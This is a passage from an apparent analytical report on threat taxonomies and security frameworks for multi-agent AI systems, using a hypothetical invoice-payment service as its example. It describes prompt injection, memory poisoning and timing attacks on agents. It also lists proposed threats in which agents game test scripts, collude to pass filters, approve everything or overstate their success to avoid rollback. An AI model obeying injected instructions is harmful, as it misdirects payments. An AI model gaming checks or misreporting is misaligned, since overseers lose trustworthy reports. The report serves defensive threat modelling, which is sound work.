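Names are not a reliable guide to whether two entries describe the same threat. A practical test is whether one control could stop the first but not the second, in which case they are separate threats. If the receiving agent checks digital signatures, it will reject both a message from an impostor and a message altered in transit, so these can share an entry. If the real email agent passes on a false account number without detecting that it is false, the message still has a valid signature, so this threat needs its own entry.

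Duplicates also arise when a list has separate entries for an attack's cause and its effect. OWASP's taxonomy has an entry for memory poisoning (T1), but poisoned memory also appears as a scenario under tool misuse (T2). If an attacker plants an account number in the shared memory and the payment agent uses it, both entries apply. Counting the case twice gives extra credit to any document that recommends memory checks. The list can avoid this by putting each attack under the point where the attacker gets in and noting the harm separately.

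A list's level of detail changes the measured coverage even when the guidance stays the same. If a document gives adequate guidance on every threat in a list of ten except tool misuse, its coverage is 90%. If the list replaces tool misuse with the six scenarios that OWASP gives for it, the same document covers 9 of 15 entries, or 60%. The longer list is no more correct than the shorter one, but it counts tool misuse six times instead of once.

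Dividing an entry makes sense when guidance could address one part and ignore another. For the invoice service, tool misuse should be at least two entries: an agent calling a tool it has no reason to use, and an agent calling the right tool with the wrong values. A document that recommends short lists of permitted tools helps with the first, but the payment agent can still send money to the wrong account. Separating attacks by the wording of the hidden instruction is less useful because the same controls apply.

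OWASP's 17 threats are a reasonable base for a company's own list, because they are specific to agents and few enough to read in full. The company can then go through MAESTRO's layers to find parts of the system that the list doesn't cover. Each entry should keep its original number and the version of its source, because some users of the taxonomy have numbered their own additions from T16 upwards, so T16 may refer to different threats in different documents.

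### The list of 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues instead generated a list from a description of how companies build multi-agent systems. The description has 86 chapters in ten parts, from the basics of agents to human oversight. They prompted a generative AI model to reason like an attacker about each component, connection and pattern of operation in the description. The model also had to explain why each threat differed from those that affect a single AI model with no memory between runs. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats in twelve domains.

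A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then reviewed the candidates for accuracy, scope and repetition, and the team revised or removed the faulty ones. The list used for scoring has 193 items in nine categories.

| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| Data leakage | 34 |
| Non-determinism | 34 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 |
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 |
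| Memory poisoning | 16 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 |
| Injection | 7 |

The method section gives no rule for reducing about 1,700 candidates to 193 items, or twelve domains to nine categories. The abstract mentions validation by domain experts, but the method section describes only one reviewer, so readers cannot tell whether a second would have kept the same threats. One of the ten parts of the description is about NVIDIA's NeMo software, which may have biased the candidates towards systems built with it. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that the items are plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed weaknesses or real incidents.

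Some of the entries are very good. One describes an attacker who takes over a coordinating agent and has it call payment tools with values from another agent's documents, which is close to the main danger in the invoice service. Another covers requests that are approved automatically if nobody answers. An attacker can submit one on a Friday with a two-hour limit, and the action runs before anyone returns on Monday. OWASP's taxonomy has a general entry on overwhelmed human reviewers but none on this attack.

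Other entries are mostly about computing infrastructure. They include unencrypted links between graphics processors, cached data that expires at different times, and processors that fail together because they share a power supply. These faults can affect many large services, whether or not they use agents. They could affect the invoice service too, for instance if the payment agent read an outdated account number from a cache. But a company that rents its models cannot inspect the provider's processors, and advice on such faults fits better in guidance on data centres. If a document about agents leaves this advice out, its measured coverage of the list still falls.

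Overlaps between entries are easy to find. One entry on tool visibility describes how suggestions inside a document can run tools unseen and how chat windows do not show which tools produced an answer. Two later entries under a different item repeat these problems. Poisoned memories and knowledge bases appear under agent-tool coupling, although memory poisoning has its own category. Guidance on any of these subjects can therefore count more than once.

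The items also differ greatly in breadth. One covers data leaks from the planning state of a single search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search. Another covers the poisoning of tool choice through nearly every form of reinforcement learning, including false rewards, corrupted demonstrations and harmful training exercises, yet each counts as one of the 193 items. None of the sixteen frameworks scored above the minimum on the vaguest item, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which is unsurprising because guidance can't address an unspecified risk.

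The claim that having several agents amplifies the problem appears in many entries, sometimes with little support. This is probably a side effect of the instruction to explain how each threat differs from single-model risks. In an entry on attackers who hijack keyboard shortcuts on approval screens, for example, the only stated link to multi-agent systems is that approval decisions may affect trust in other agents.

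Category size also affects any total score. Data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation together make up 102 of the 193 items (53%), while injection makes up 7 (4%), although injected instructions also appear in other categories. Nothing in the method suggests that these proportions reflect how often the attacks happen or how much harm they cause. The list is more useful as a source of detailed entries for a company's own list than as a checklist to adopt whole.

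### Proposed additions to OWASP's multi-agent guide

Even a carefully merged list contains only threats that somebody has thought of. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, argue that security work should anticipate failures that are possible in principle, without waiting for incidents. In August 2025 they proposed 17 further classes of threat, and judged that the OWASP guide covered seven of them in part and ten not at all.

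The last column of the table gives the closest entry in the taxonomy that OWASP published four months later.

| Proposed threat | Example | Guide's coverage, August 2025 | OWASP taxonomy, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning collapse | Vague subgoals lead the next agent to try invalid actions | None | Partly T5 |
| Metric overfitting | Agents add keywords that satisfy a test script | None | None |
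| Unsafe delegation escalation | A checking agent inherits permission to carry out tasks | None | T3, Privilege Compromise |
| Evaluation framework failures | A vague benchmark lets invented answers pass | None | None |
| Delegation pressure | A planning agent overrides a checker's objections | None | None |
| Affective prompt framing | A confident tone wins approval for faulty work | None | None |
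| Emergent covert coordination | Two agents develop a code that passes a content filter | None | None |
| Heterogeneous multi-agent exploits | An attacker splits a forbidden task between two models | None | Partly T13 and T14 |
| Context distortion | A security filter removes a detail that changes a query's meaning | None | None |
| Context confusion | A checker mixes up messages from different agents | None | None |
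| Goal drift | A task changes slightly at each handover | Partial | None for drift without an attacker |
| Hallucinated inference | A checker accepts another agent's invention | Partial | T5 |
| Emergent collusion | A checker approves everything to keep success rates high | Partial | None |
| Trust misuse between legitimate agents | An agent overstates its success to avoid a rollback | Partial | Partly T7 |
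| Multi-agent backdoors | Hidden functions in a model let its copies coordinate | Partial | T13, "infectious backdoor" |
| Emergent insider threats | Agents with conflicting goals attack a checking agent | Partial | Partly T7 |
| Supply chain social engineering | AI-written messages wear down a software maintainer | Partial | Partly T17 |

Nine of the proposal's 17 threats have no counterpart in OWASP's later taxonomy. The other eight do, but this is weak evidence that OWASP adopted them, because T1 to T15 were already in its list before the proposal. Version 1.1 added threats involving protocol abuse (T16) and supply chains (T17), and OWASP links its infectious backdoor scenario to a different research paper. The proposal was meant to extend OWASP's multi-agent guide, but version 1.0 of that guide cannot reflect the proposal because it was published earlier, in April 2025.

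Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt may have overstated some of the framework's gaps. They write that it does not treat flawed benchmarks as a target for attack, but Huang's original fifth layer already included adversaries who manipulate benchmarks with poisoned data or biased tests. Their proposal adds the case where the agents themselves game the test.

Several of the nine are quality failures that need no attacker, and a company could reasonably leave those to ordinary testing. For the invoice service, though, context distortion should still be on the list. Suppose a supplier's new account number is stored in the shared memory with a note that nobody has confirmed it, and a security filter shortens the entry before it reaches the payment agent. If the filter drops the note, the payment agent treats the number like any other and sends the money.

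## Scoring guidance against the list

Once a company has its list of threats, someone has to read each guidance document and judge how much it helps with each threat. Nguyen and colleagues did this for 16 frameworks and 193 threats, which required 3,088 scores. They call the result the first empirical comparison of frameworks for multi-agent system security.

### The scale and the ranking

A score of 1 means the framework gives minimal guidance on the threat, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific measure against it. Suppose the threat is that the payment agent in the invoice service sends money to the wrong account. A framework that recommends that companies have a person supervise their AI systems might score a 2, because a supervisor could notice the payment. To score a 3, it would have to recommend a specific measure, such as comparing the account number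 in every transfer with a verified supplier register.

On this scale, the formula for coverage is:

coverage = items scoring 2 or 3 ÷ 193

The table shows ten of the sixteen frameworks. The item counts are calculated from the published percentages, except for Cisco's scanner, where the percentage is calculated from the count.

| Framework | What it is | Items covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
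| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Five documents on agents, including the Top 10 | 126 | 65.3% |
| CDAO toolkit | Generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | 120 | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | Nine threats and six control strategies for agents, by two authors at Amazon Web Services | 120 | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack catalogue, spring 2025 release | 102 | 52.8% |
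| ENISA framework | Practices for securing AI from the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2023 | 98 | 50.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Governance framework, scored together with NIST's taxonomy of attacks | 94 | 48.7% |
| Google's secure agents guide | Principles and architecture for agents | 85 | 44.0% |
| GAO framework | Accountability practices from the US Government Accountability Office, 2021 | 79 | 40.9% |
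| Cisco A2A Scanner | Security analysis of one protocol for messages between agents | 28 | 14.5% |
| DIU guidelines | Worksheets from the US Defense Innovation Unit | 12 | 6.2% |

Most of this coverage is shallow. OWASP's documents give direct, specific guidance on only 28 of the 126 items they cover, and moderate or indirect guidance on the rest. The equivalent figures are 19 of 102 for ATLAS, 9 of 120 for the CDAO toolkit and 6 of 120 for ATFAA-SHIELD. Counting only direct guidance would move ATLAS from fourth place to second.

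A score of 2 can mean little, as the GAO framework shows. GAO published it in 2021, before LLM agents were in common use, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves write that it contains no specific technical controls. Yet it covers 79 items, all with a score of 2. For instance, one of its practices calls for human supervision, and they count this as a reason to design approval steps that don't wear people out. Cisco's scanner prescribes digital signatures, two-way authentication and protection against replayed messages, but covers only 28 items because it deals with a single protocol. If the agents in the invoice service used that protocol, its owner would probably learn more from Cisco's scanner than from the GAO framework.

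### What the composite score rewards

Nguyen and colleagues also rank the frameworks by maturity. Their composite score gives 60% of the weight to the average score and 40% to coverage. The average first has to fit a scale from 0 to 1, which means subtracting 1 and dividing by 2. OWASP's average is 1.798, so its composite is:

0.6 × (1.798 − 1)/2 + 0.4 × 0.653 = 0.24 + 0.26 = 0.50

The same formula gives 0.449 for the CDAO toolkit and 0.445 for ATFAA-SHIELD, which come second and third.

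The two parts of the formula overlap, because every covered item also raises the average. An item with a 2 adds one point above the minimum and an item with a 3 adds two, so the formula reduces to:

composite = 0.7 × coverage + 0.3 × share of items scoring 3

The composite therefore mostly measures coverage. A document with moderate guidance on every threat, but direct guidance on none, would score 0.70, well above OWASP. A document with a specific measure against half of the threats and nothing on the rest would score 0.50. Both documents have a simple average of exactly 2, so that average cannot distinguish them.

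This is a general problem with averaging an ordinal scale, whose numbers show order but not distance. The steps from minimal to moderate guidance and from moderate to specific may not be equally useful. For the owner of the invoice service, the second step is probably more useful, because an engineer can build a check of account numbers but would need further instructions to build "appropriate oversight".

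### Scores by category

Memory poisoning has the highest mean score across the sixteen frameworks, at 1.578, and non-determinism has the lowest, at 1.231. The scale starts at 1, so a mean of 1.231 is only 12% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest, and 1.578 is 29% of the way.

| Category | Items | Mean of 16 frameworks | Best framework | Its average | Fewest items it can cover |
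|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 16 | 1.578 | OWASP | 2.12 | 9 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | 1.543 | ATLAS | 2.06 | 9 |
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | 1.37–1.54 | OWASP | 2.00 | 11 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | 1.37–1.54 | OWASP | 2.16 | 11 |
| Injection | 7 | 1.37–1.54 | OWASP, CDAO and ATLAS | 2.14 | 4 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | 1.37–1.54 | ENISA | 1.83 | 5 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | 1.369 | ATLAS | 2.09 | 19 |
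| Data leakage | 34 | 1.340 | CDAO | 1.71 | 12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | 1.231 | CDAO | 1.68 | 12 |

The ranges are for four categories whose means lie between those of workflow architecture and trust exploitation. Nguyen and colleagues write that OWASP leads in five categories, but in their results it ranks first in four, including one tie.

The abstract makes a more serious mistake when it states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. In the ranking, one framework covers 65.3% of the whole list, which would be impossible if it covered at most half of every category.

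The category averages show where the statement fails. OWASP averages 2.16 over the 19 identity items, a total of 41 points. With the minimum score of one each, the items would total 19, so the covered items must supply the other 22 points. Each can add at most two, so OWASP covers at least 11 of the 19 items, or 58%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other categories. In six of the nine categories, at least one framework must cover a majority of the items.

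Nguyen and colleagues may have meant averages across frameworks. Elsewhere they write that no category's mean reaches 1.6, which they treat as the level at which most frameworks give meaningful coverage. This version of the claim holds for the three weakest categories but is uncertain for memory poisoning, because a mean of 1.578 is consistent with anything from 29% to 58% coverage, depending on how many scores are 3s.

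A company can use several frameworks, so the best score for each threat matters more than the mean. Only five items score a 1 in all sixteen frameworks. They are the exploitation of efficiency and resource limits, data leakage from Monte Carlo tree search, non-determinism in that algorithm and in a second planning method, and the catch-all entry on other trust risks. The other 188 items (97%) have moderate or better guidance in at least one framework.

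That figure is much more encouraging than 65.3%, but few companies will read sixteen frameworks, and much of the guidance will be of the GAO kind. The totals also don't show which two or three documents go best together. OWASP's guidance and the CDAO toolkit could cover mostly the same items or fill each other's gaps. To find out, the company needs the scores for each item. It should keep the highest score for each threat and note the document and passage it came from.

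### Agreement between scorers

OWASP leads the CDAO toolkit by six items, about 3% of the list. If a second scorer changed six of OWASP's 2s to 1s, the two would tie. Nguyen and colleagues present the scores without saying who assigned them, and they report no repeat scoring or measure of agreement.

Other research suggests that two careful readers' scores could easily differ by more than 3%. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, people independently judged whether passages acknowledged any AI risk. Agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An LLM agreed with the human coders somewhat better, at 0.64 to 0.88. Deciding whether guidance is minimal or moderate is probably harder than noticing a risk, so agreement on the sixteen frameworks could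 well be lower.

Reviewers can do better with a narrower question and more checking. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) audited three standards: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each one line by line and independently noted any recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was between 0.84 and 0.90. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the findings, mainly the most serious, and a finding was kept only if at least three experts accepted it.

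This is a much stronger procedure than a single set of scores, but the published percentages have problems. According to the abstract, NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The formula for this figure divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number found. For NIST, the counts in the text are 49 and 78, which gives 62.8% rather than 69.23%.

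| Standard | Serious concerns | All concerns | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 49 | 78 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 19 | 30 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 17 | 28 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

On these counts, the three standards are almost level, and the ICO toolkit's apparently large gap disappears. The percentage is the share of the faults found in a standard that are serious, not a measure of coverage. A standard whose only fault was serious would have a gap of 100%, while one with fifty serious faults and fifty minor ones would have a gap of 50%.

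Scorers who use different scales can also rank the same documents differently, as the conflicting verdicts on ATLAS show. Chang and colleagues rank it below both OWASP and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on multi-agent systems and tools. But they gave one verdict for the whole subject, so readers can't easily trace where they disagree with Nguyen and colleagues. With separate scores for each threat, readers can at least look up the passages and argue about them.

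### Silence and general language

The three-point scale gives a 1 both to a document that mentions a threat in passing and to one that never mentions it. This doesn't affect coverage, which counts only 2s and 3s, but it makes the averages hard to interpret. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post that scores laws and company policies, allows a zero and gives Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 0.0 on economic and systemic risks. On the three-point scale, the same omission would average 1.0, which would look like a small amount of guidance.

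Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, use a stricter three-point scale to score 684 US federal documents on AI, including proposals that never became law, against 24 kinds of risk. A document gets a 1 if it does not mention the risk, a 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 if it requires measures with clear procedures. A document that offers only general support would therefore often get a 2 on both scales, but Hung and colleagues call that minimal coverage, while Nguyen and colleagues count it as moderate.

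Hung and colleagues also report breadth and depth separately. Breadth is the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that score a 3. Multi-agent risks appear in 9 of the 684 documents (1.3%), and only one of the nine gives them good coverage. Attacks on AI systems and their security weaknesses appear in 332 documents, of which 73 (22%) give them good coverage. Reporting both figures keeps readers from mistaking many brief mentions for thorough coverage. The same approach would suit the sixteen frameworks. OWASP would have a breadth of 65.3% of the list and a depth of 22%, while the CDAO toolkit would have almost the same breadth but a depth of only 7.5%.

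Hung and colleagues also count a risk as covered only if the document addresses the risk itself, so a general description of committees and responsibilities is not enough. Under that rule, the GAO framework would probably lose many of its 79 items, and NIST's governance framework would lose some too. The lower scores would mean only that a general duty to manage risk no longer counts as guidance on every risk a company might manage, not that the documents are worse.

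Even with such a rule, scorers may be too generous. Hung and colleagues use scores from an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that LLM scoring tends to find coverage where a document merely contains governance language. A systematic validation is still under way, according to *The MIT AI Governance Map*. Requiring a quotation for every score of 2 or 3 is a simple safeguard, since a second reader can then check whether the quoted sentence is relevant to the threat.

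A low score does not always mean protection is missing. Only 93 of the 684 documents mention finance, although a panel of experts gave the sector the highest vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks. Hung and colleagues point out that finance is already heavily regulated and that their dataset mostly leaves out laws not specific to AI. Similarly, a company that scores only AI guidance for its invoice service will miss the rules its bank already applies to transfers.

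### Giving threats different weights

In the comparison of sixteen frameworks, every item counts the same, whether it could lose a company all its money or only slow its system down. Madhavan and colleagues instead score the risk of each concern by multiplying its probability (from 1 for unlikely to 5 for frequent) by its severity (from 1 for negligible to 4 for catastrophic). A company can weight the threats on its list in the same way.

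Suppose the list for the invoice service has four threats. The company rates a payment to a false account as likely (4) and critical (3), for a risk score of 12. It rates the other three as seldom (2) and moderate (2), for a score of 4 each. A document that covers only the three lesser threats has 75% coverage. Weighted by risk score, it covers 12 of 24 points, or 50%, which better reflects how exposed the company still is.

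Multiplying ranks has the same weakness as averaging them, because a threat rated 4 for probability is not exactly twice as likely as one rated 2. The ratings are also guesses, as Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge about their own. But equal weights are a guess too, and clearly a worse one for a payment service. The company can test how much its guesses matter by changing a few ratings and checking whether the documents' order changes.

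### What the comparison leaves out

Some of the sixteen entries combine several documents. OWASP's score of 65.3% is for five documents together, so a company that reads only the Top 10 should expect less coverage. NIST's risk framework is scored together with the taxonomy of attacks published alongside it, but NIST's profile for generative AI is a separate entry in the lower part of the ranking. A publisher's scores can therefore depend on how the scorer groups its documents.

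The choice of frameworks also affects the category means. Nine of the sixteen come mainly from US federal bodies, and several are statements of principle that were not intended to give technical advice. Without them, the means would probably be higher. The means are therefore weak evidence about security guidance as a whole.

Some important documents are not among the sixteen, including the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which already existed at the time. A company choosing guidance today would also have to do its own scoring of the newer documents on agents, including the six agencies' guide and OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*. OWASP's score of 65.3% may understate what its current documents cover.

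*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) also runs the comparison in reverse to find threats missing from its own list. It looks there for each of the twelve risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile. Seven have a direct match, four have a partial match, and intellectual property has none. The taxonomy reports that as a gap rather than forcing it into another category. The owner of the invoice service could do the same with the ten entries in OWASP's Top 10 and add any threat missing from the company's own list before scoring starts.

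## Sorting threats and controls by lifecycle phase

The scores show which threats a document covers, but not when someone has to act on its advice. Sorting the results by lifecycle phase helps show this timing if everyone defines "phase" the same way.

### One weakness in several phases

A single threat can reasonably be filed under design, development or operation. For example, if the designers let the payment agent take account numbers from the shared memory, which the email agent can change, the weakness enters in the design phase. Developers could still fix it by adding a check against the supplier register. If nobody does, an attacker can exploit it in operation with a forged invoice.

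MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a public list of software and hardware weaknesses, avoids the problem by listing separately when the weakness can enter, how to mitigate it and how to detect it. The weakness can enter during architecture and design, implementation, system configuration, integration or bundling (packaging the model with other software). Most attacks happen during operation, which is not on that first list but does appear under mitigations, because a separate program can check the model's output while the system runs. The detection methods include both design reviews and test attacks.

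*AgentWard* (2026) uses "lifecycle" differently, to mean the stages of an agent's run: initialization, input, memory, decision and execution. In that sense, the invoice service goes through most of a lifecycle every time it handles an invoice. A filter on incoming email belongs to the input stage of a run, but somebody still has to design, build, install and maintain it.

The two meanings are easy to mix up. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) review 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. They define six phases: specification, design, implementation, testing, deployment and operation. But their count of papers by phase omits specification and uses eight labels, three of which (input, memory and execution) are stages of a run. The eight counts add up to 92, so some papers must appear under more than one label. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*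 (2026) argues more generally that most classifications sort threats mainly by one dimension, such as lifecycle stage or agent component, although these dimensions depend on one another.

### How the phase schemes differ

The UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which CISA (2023) announced on 26 November 2023, divide the lifecycle into four phases: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The 2026 guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners uses almost the same phase names but often puts the same control in a different phase.

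| Control | UK NCSC and partners, 2023 | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Design | Deployment; also development, in an appendix |
| Checks on inputs | Design | Development; in general terms, design |
| Least privilege | Design | Design and operation |
| Red teaming (test attacks) | Deployment | Development and operation |
| Incident response plans | Deployment | Deployment; also development, in the appendix |
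| Logging | Operation; audit logs for customers under deployment | Development and operation |

Much of the difference comes from the intended readers. The 2023 guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems, for whom deployment means releasing a product. They put red teaming under deployment because a provider should do it before release. The deployment chapter of the 2026 guide is mainly for vendors and operators, and covers adding agents to an existing system. It includes threat modelling because a new agent changes the threats to the rest of the system.

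The guides therefore don't contradict each other, but a scorer can easily misread them. Someone who looked for threat modelling only in the 2026 guide's design chapter would find a general remark about understanding threats and might record a gap. A scorer might also count one control twice, because the 2026 guide recommends tool descriptions without persuasive language under both development and operation.

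Some kinds of control don't belong to a single phase. A table in *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research organisation RAND, lists logging, security testing, incident response and network boundaries under all four phases, but runtime monitoring under only the last two.

The CDAO toolkit divides the work more finely. It came out in December 2024 to help leaders of the US Defense Department's generative AI projects apply the department's rules, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). Nguyen and colleagues describe seven stages with checkpoints between them. Stage 4 includes detecting poisoned data, listing software components and running security tests, which would fall under development in most of the other schemes. Seven stages make it clearer when each task is due, but they are harder to compare with a four-phase guide.

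Other schemes merge phases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats design and development as one stage, in which the main architectural decisions become fixed, and finds that agreement on practice is strongest at this stage. Separating the two helps a company that builds its own invoice service, because changing a plan takes less work than changing finished code. The distinction matters little to a company that buys the service ready-made, since the vendor handles both design and development.

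Merging deployment with operation is riskier. Chen and colleagues point out that a company may install a tool once and then run it through many sessions while its permissions and policies change. If one phase covers both, a careful check at installation can hide the absence of any later checks. Deployment has also received little research. Chen and colleagues count 7 papers on deployment and 20 on operation, and most of those 20 deal with operation only in passing.

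### Phase scores for the sixteen frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues use three phases, with no separate phase for deployment. They assign each of their nine threat categories as a whole to one phase, then average the scores, which run from 1 to 3. Their phase comparison shows the four frameworks with the highest overall coverage.

| Phase | Threat categories | Items | Averages given in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
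| Design | Agent-tool coupling; identity and provenance; workflow architecture | 56 | OWASP 2.054, ATLAS 1.732, ATFAA-SHIELD 1.714 |
| Development | Memory poisoning; timing and monitoring | 28 | CDAO toolkit 1.929 |
| Operation | Injection; data leakage; trust exploitation; non-determinism | 109 | CDAO toolkit 1.651, OWASP 1.642, ATLAS 1.532 |

The study sorts threats, not controls, into phases, so these averages don't measure how good a document's advice is for people working in each phase. For example, it classes identity threats as design threats, so a document earns design points for recommending that software check an agent's identity at every request, even though that check runs during operation.

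Assigning whole categories to a single phase also puts some threats in odd places. The attack in which somebody submits a request on a Friday and the system automatically approves it when a time limit expires before Monday belongs to agent-tool coupling, so it counts as a design threat. The remedy may well be a design decision to reject requests that nobody answers. But the attack happens in operation, and staff could be the ones who set the time limit at deployment.

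### Moving one category

The placement of timing and monitoring is the most doubtful. Developers build monitoring tools, which is a reason to count the category under development, but the monitoring itself happens during operation. Moving its 12 items changes one of the study's results. The calculation below is this report's own, based on the published averages.

1. *Turn averages into points.* Every score is a whole number, so an average multiplied by the number of items must give a whole total, apart from rounding. OWASP has 1.798 × 193 = 347 points overall, 2.054 × 56 = 115 in design and 1.642 × 109 = 179 in operation.
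2. *Find OWASP's development total.* The remainder is 347 − 115 − 179 = 53 points. The CDAO toolkit has 1.929 × 28 = 54.
3. *Split OWASP's 53 points.* OWASP averages 2.12 on the 16 memory items, which is 34 points. That leaves 19 for timing and monitoring.
4. *Split the CDAO toolkit's 54 points.* OWASP alone has the best memory score, so the toolkit has at most 33 points there. ENISA's framework alone has the best timing score, at 1.83 × 12 = 22 points, so the toolkit has at most 21. Only 33 + 21 makes 54.
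5. *Move timing and monitoring.* Development now has 16 items and operation has 121. The CDAO toolkit's operation total rises from 180 to 201, and OWASP's from 179 to 198.

Step 4 assumes the study would have named both frameworks if they had tied, as it does for injection. The table shows the result and a second test, which leaves timing in development and moves memory poisoning to operation instead.

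| Arrangement | OWASP, development | CDAO, development | OWASP, operation | CDAO, operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53/28 = 1.89 | 54/28 = 1.93 | 179/109 = 1.64 | 180/109 = 1.65 |
| Timing moved to operation | 34/16 = 2.13 | 33/16 = 2.06 | 198/121 = 1.64 | 201/121 = 1.66 |
| Memory poisoning moved to operation | 19/12 = 1.58 | 21/12 = 1.75 | 213/125 = 1.70 | 213/125 = 1.70 |

Moving timing to operation puts OWASP ahead in development and leaves the CDAO toolkit ahead in operation. Moving memory poisoning to operation instead is also easy to defend, because in the invoice service a false account number enters the memory while the system is running. OWASP and the CDAO toolkit would then tie in operation, and development would include only timing and monitoring, where ENISA's framework is ahead of both.

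Even in the original arrangement, the CDAO toolkit leads each of these phases by a single point, so one changed score could produce a tie. Neither lead is a good reason to choose the toolkit over OWASP. OWASP leads the design phase by a much larger margin, with 115 points to 97 for ATLAS.

### What dominates the operation score

Non-determinism and data leakage, the two categories with the lowest means across the sixteen frameworks, make up 68 of the 109 operation items (62%), so a framework's operation average depends mainly on them. If the study had assigned them to other phases, guidance on operation would score considerably higher.

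Nguyen and colleagues attribute ATLAS's low operation average to its emphasis on identifying threats at design time over defending a running system. The category scores suggest that the average instead reflects uneven coverage across types of threat. On the 41 items for injection and trust exploitation, ATLAS averages 2.10 and the CDAO toolkit 1.59. On the 68 items for non-determinism and data leakage, ATLAS averages 1.19 and the CDAO toolkit 1.69.

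ATLAS is thus strong on some operation threats and very weak on others. The owner of the invoice service worries most about hidden instructions and agents that trust one another's messages. ATLAS is better than the CDAO toolkit on those threats, although it ranks lower for operation as a whole.

### Recording three phases for each threat

A single phase label loses too much information about a threat. A better record lists where the threat enters, where it can be stopped, and where it shows. A threat enters in the phase when the weakness becomes part of the system, not when an attack happens. It can be stopped in any phase when somebody could remove the weakness or block its effects, and it shows in the phase when somebody could notice the problem.

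Google's *SAIF Risk Map* uses a similar record, with the headings "introduced", "exposed" and "mitigated", but mostly lists parts of the system under them instead of phases. It describes prompt injection as inherent in AI models. The risk is exposed in the model and its input handling during use, and mitigations include filtering, training and evaluation. Rogue actions, Google's term for unintended actions that a model's output triggers in another component, are introduced when a company connects agents or plugins. They are exposed when people use the application, and mitigations include minimal permissions.

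Engineers can tell from the component where to work, and managers can tell from the phase when the work is due and who has to do it. The table sorts four threats to the invoice service by phase, and its third column lists some possible measures.

| Threat | Enters | Can be stopped | Shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| False account number in shared memory | Design, when the payment agent is allowed to rely on notes from the email agent | Design: take account numbers only from the supplier register. Development: test with forged invoices and fix what fails. Operation: hold the first payment to a new account | Development, if a test finds it; otherwise operation, perhaps when the real supplier complains |
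| Provider changes a tool's description | Operation, when the new text arrives | Deployment: set the system to accept only the approved text. Operation: review each change before use | Operation, as a changed description or unusual values in tool calls |
| Bank credential without a spending limit | Deployment, when staff connect the real account | Deployment: set a limit at the bank | Deployment, if somebody reviews the settings; otherwise operation, after a large transfer |
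| Same invoice leads to different actions | Design, when the model is free to choose its steps | Design: let ordinary software fix the order of steps. Development: repeat each test and correct unstable behaviour | Development, in repeated tests; operation, in the logs |

The company can then score guidance separately for each phase:

phase coverage = threats with at least moderate guidance for that phase ÷ threats that somebody can stop in that phase

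In each of the table's four phases, somebody can stop two of the four threats. Suppose a document gives good advice only on testing with forged invoices and on repeating tests. It covers 2 of 4 threats overall, or 50%. By phase, it covers 2 of 2 threats in development and none in design, deployment or operation. The overall figure doesn't show that a company whose invoice service is already running would have to return to development to use that advice.

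Each piece of advice belongs in the phase when somebody has to act on it, whatever chapter it comes from. Some measures need entries in two phases. For example, developers have to build a way to restore the shared memory from an earlier copy, and operators have to use it. If a document covers only how to build it, operators may have a restore function but no instructions for deciding when to use it.

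Buyers of a ready-made service should look first for threats that nobody can stop in deployment or operation. The only such threat in the table is that the same invoice can lead to different actions. Buyers can notice this in the logs but would need the vendor to change the design or improve the testing, so they should ask about it before signing a contract.

The record also needs updating, because a running system can return to an earlier phase. MITRE recommends repeating prompt injection tests whenever a new model comes into use or a model's weights change, and running each test several times because results can vary. The UK NCSC and its partners recommend treating major updates like new versions, since changes to data, models or prompts can alter a system's behaviour. If the provider replaces the email agent's model in March, the company has development work to do that month, even if the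 invoice service has been running for a year.

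## Design: what the guidance asks for

Before anyone writes code for the invoice service, its designers must decide which tools and data each agent gets, how agents prove their identity, which messages agents trust, which steps need a person's approval, and what stays separate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cover these decisions in one chapter of their guide. Some of their advice on roles and permissions is in the development and deployment chapters, but designers need it too.

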